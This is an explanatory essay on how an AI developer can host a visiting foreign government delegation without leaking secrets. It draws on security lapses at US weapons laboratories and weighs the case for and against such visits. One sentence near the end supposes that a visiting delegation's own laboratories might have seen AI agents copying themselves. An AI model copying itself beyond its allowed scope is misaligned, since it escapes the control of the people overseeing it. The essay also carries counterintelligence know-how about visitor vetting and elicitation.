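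The route should run from the entrance to a meeting room without passing anyone's desk, and a security officer should walk it beforehand to check whiteboards, screens and notices for sensitive information. GAO found that some laboratory staff had escorted visitors improperly or entered controlled areas through back doors, and that a newsletter available to foreign guests discussed the development of certain computer codes. A delegation of twelve needs at least three or four escorts, because some guests will leave the group to use the restroom or take a call. The visitors will still see the layout of the floor and the faces of the people they meet.

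Phones, watches and laptops should stay outside the meeting room. At one weapons laboratory, foreign visitors used their own laptops unsupervised in rooms with live network connections. At another site, managers discouraged random searches during working hours. Visiting officials may refuse to hand over their phones because they fear that the host will tamper with them. They can instead leave the phones at their hotel or embassy, or seal them in bags that they keep in sight. Delegates can still take notes, and twelve people can divide up what each should memorize.

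The company can run the demonstration on a computer with no connection to its internal network. Large models need too much hardware to run this way, so staff might instead use an ordinary customer account with no special privileges. Employees at the laboratories had left computers on and unattended without password protection, which could give a visitor access. A locked-down machine prevents this, but visitors can still see what is on the screen, and the speed of the model's answers may give an expert some idea of its size or hardware.

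Briefings should include everyone who will meet the delegation, from the receptionist to the chief executive. Many hosts at DOE's laboratories had never seen the security plan for their own visitor. GAO reported that the department's security literature also acknowledged that few employees understood the importance of unclassified but sensitive information. Staff can practice leaving a guest's half-right remark uncorrected. It is even better to choose hosts who know the evaluation well but know little about the training methods, because they can't reveal those methods in any detail. Dinner is harder to control because senior executives usually attend, and they know the most.

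At the end of each day, a security officer should interview the hosts separately and write down the questions the visitors asked them. In the 1990s the laboratories' counterintelligence officers debriefed only a sample of hosts. A company receiving a single delegation can interview every host, but some may not have noticed their own mistakes or may be too embarrassed to admit them.

After the visit, the host should first deactivate any badges and accounts it gave the delegates, because one laboratory revoked a researcher's assignment but left his badge working. One employee should handle all later correspondence with the delegates, and for at least a year staff should report any invitation, job offer or online contact connected with the visit. A competent intelligence service may wait more than a year to make contact, or use someone who was not in the delegation.

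### The chance that someone has a file

In the mid-1990s, about 4 percent of the background checks that DOE obtained on people from sensitive countries returned adverse information. If each of the twelve officials independently had a 4 percent chance of having such a file, then:

chance that none of them has one: 0.96¹² ≈ 0.61

chance that at least one does: 1 − 0.61 ≈ 0.39, or 39 percent

The result depends on assumptions that may well be wrong. Livermore accounted for 700 of the 892 checks behind the 4 percent, so they were not a random sample of laboratory visitors. The figure also doesn't describe officials of any one country today. Employees of a government's security ministries may be much more likely to have files than visiting physicists. If each of the twelve had a 10 percent chance of having a file, the chance that at least one did would rise to 72 percent. But a ministry that expects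 a check can pick people with clean records.

It is also doubtful that one delegate's chance of having a file is independent of another's, because delegates come from the same few offices. In the extreme case, 4 percent of delegations consist entirely of people with files, and the rest include no one with a file. Each individual's chance is still 4 percent, but the chance that a given delegation includes someone with a file falls from 39 percent to 4 percent.

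Even if the check works perfectly and the company turns away everyone it flags, the remaining officials will write a report when they get home, as their job requires, and their intelligence service can read it. Vetting is still worthwhile because it may keep out a trained recruiter or someone with a history of hacking, but it cannot protect anything the company shows the whole group.

Protection therefore depends mainly on what the delegates see and hear. For each slide and answer, the company can ask whether it would mind a foreign minister reading the content in a memo. If so, the company should leave it out, however friendly or well vetted the guests are.

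American and Russian weapons specialists once worked on a harder version of this problem. In August 2000, a Russian delegation came to Los Alamos to watch instruments measure a plutonium weapon component whose design was secret. An "information barrier" hid the measurements, and the Russians saw only lights showing whether the component had passed each test, such as whether it contained more than a set amount of plutonium. A developer could similarly let delegates choose questions from an agreed list and show them only whether the model's safeguards held. But the delegates would have to trust the equipment, and any who suspected a trick would want to look inside it.

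### A longer stay and a return visit

The same company might also accept a foreign researcher for a year, or send its own people to see the delegation's laboratories in return. These arrangements carry different risks:

| | Two-day delegation | Year-long assignee | Developer's staff on a return visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time together | About 16 working hours | About 1,900 working hours | A few days, including evenings |
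| Who controls the setting | The developer | The developer, less closely as the months pass | The foreign government |
| Likely way to lose a secret | An answer to a prepared question | Trust and gradually wider access | Elicitation, or tampering with a laptop |
| Most useful safeguard | Limits on what the company shows | A background check and regular reviews of access | Careful choice of travelers, and empty devices |

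An assignee who stays for a year spends about 120 times as many working hours in the building as the delegation. The company can't escort someone for that long, so it has to rely on the assignee's honesty, and a background check matters more than it does for a delegation member.

The return visit is probably the riskiest of the three per hour, as Peter Lee's disclosures in China suggest. The travelers, unlike the visiting delegates, know the company's secrets.

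A developer that hosts a delegation may find it hard to refuse an invitation to visit in return. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's working group noted that scientific collaborations assume "quid pro quo access" to the other country's facilities. A developer should therefore decide whom it would send before it invites anyone. The safest travelers are people who can run an evaluation but have never worked on training, and their laptops should contain only their slides.

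### The case for refusing

Opponents of such visits can make a strong case even if no one steals a file. Many of a developer's useful secrets can be explained in a sentence, so a ministry can send twelve specialists, give each of them one question to ask and combine the answers at home. The company would probably never find out, which means several visits without a known incident would be little evidence that visits are safe. The delegates would also meet the people who run the evaluations and learn who is ambitious, unhappy or short of money, which could help a recruiter later. And the company has weaker defenses than the weapons laboratories, which often failed to use theirs.

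Careful planning addresses many of these concerns. Hosts who have never worked on training cannot reveal its secrets, and people who evaluate models often publish under their own names, so their identities are rarely secret. The risk of recruitment is harder to dismiss, because visitors who meet staff may learn who is unhappy, which they could not learn from published papers.

The most difficult objection to a visit is that the company could send a document instead. A visit makes sense only if it convinces the delegates of something they would not believe on paper. Watching a model fail a test they chose might do that, but a suspicious official will wonder whether the company has staged the demonstration or substituted a different model. The delegates would have to learn more about the model and the system it runs on to rule that out, and this is the information the company wants to hide.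 For many purposes, both countries' testers could instead examine a model that anyone can download, as the allied institutes did in 2024.

### The case for hosting

Supporters of hosting can point out how exposed developers already are. Their engineers go to conferences, share apartments with people from rival companies and change jobs. Linwei Ding uploaded Google's files for about a year without the company stopping him, and competitors on another continent can train models on a chatbot's answers. Compared with this, twelve people under escort for sixteen hours add very little risk. A company that cancels the visit but does not monitor its internal downloads has its priorities wrong, and the National Academies committee warned the laboratories about much the same mistake in 1999.

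A visit can also benefit people outside the company that hosts it. If an AI system causes a serious accident across a border, officials will find it easier to believe a warning from someone they have met. A rival that copies a good safety test may avoid an accident that would hurt both countries. The laboratories have a precedent for this. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's working group wrote that American efforts to secure Russian nuclear materials depended entirely on cooperation between the two countries' scientists and technicians. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said that talks with China could help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI and build confidence, VOA reported. But he thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

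The argument that a visit adds little to existing exposure could justify almost any additional risk, because each new risk looks small next to the total. The relevant comparison is between what this visit might reveal and what it might achieve. Some information is also not yet exposed. Perhaps only a few dozen people know about a weakness in an unreleased model's safeguards, and nobody can learn about it from a published paper or a public chatbot.

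The case for hosting is therefore good when the company shows methods and results that it has published or is about to publish, because the visit gives away little and the officials can ask questions that a paper does not answer. The case is poor when the company would show live results from an unreleased model, because it could give away much more and the officials still could not be sure that the demonstration was genuine.

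### What the host learns, and what a later leak could cost

The developer's staff can also learn from the delegates. If delegates ask several questions about stopping AI agents from copying themselves, their own laboratories might have seen this happen. The list of delegates shows which ministries are involved and how senior their representatives are. At Los Alamos in 1994, a visiting Chinese scientist greeted Wen Ho Lee in a way that exposed a relationship Lee had not reported.

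These gains are easy to overestimate, because a well-prepared delegation can stick to a script or ask misleading questions. The company also has to decide before the visit whether it will give its notes to the US government, and it should tell the employees who are hosting what it decided. The delegates will probably assume that it shares the notes, and may treat the company's employees as intelligence collectors when those employees travel to the delegates' country.

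The political risk of hosting a delegation lasts for years. If a company's secrets appear in a rival's model two years after a visit, critics will remember the photographs of the delegation, even if a disloyal engineer or a hacker was responsible. The exchange program between American and Chinese weapons laboratories ended after the Cox Report, although nobody had publicly traced a loss to the exchanges.

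Suspicion alone can do serious harm. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive resigned over what The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* called a scandal with an alleged Chinese spy. The allegation concerned a personal relationship, not an official visit. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reported that, before he resigned, Nvidia had said its board had no reason to believe that the company's secrets or national security had suffered.

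A developer cannot prevent such accusations, but it should prepare for them by keeping every slide, a recording of the demonstration, the escorts' logs, the hosts' notes and the government's approval. Investigators could then compare a leaked secret with what the delegates saw. If the secret never came up in the meeting room, the visit becomes a much less likely source, although an executive could still have disclosed it in an unrecorded conversation, such as at dinner.

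Employees also need protection from suspicion. In the W88 inquiry, DOE drew its suspects partly from lists of staff with Chinese contacts. A developer that asks its Chinese-speaking engineers to help with a Chinese delegation would create a similar list. It should hire outside interpreters, choose hosts by their jobs, and record that each employee attended at the company's request.
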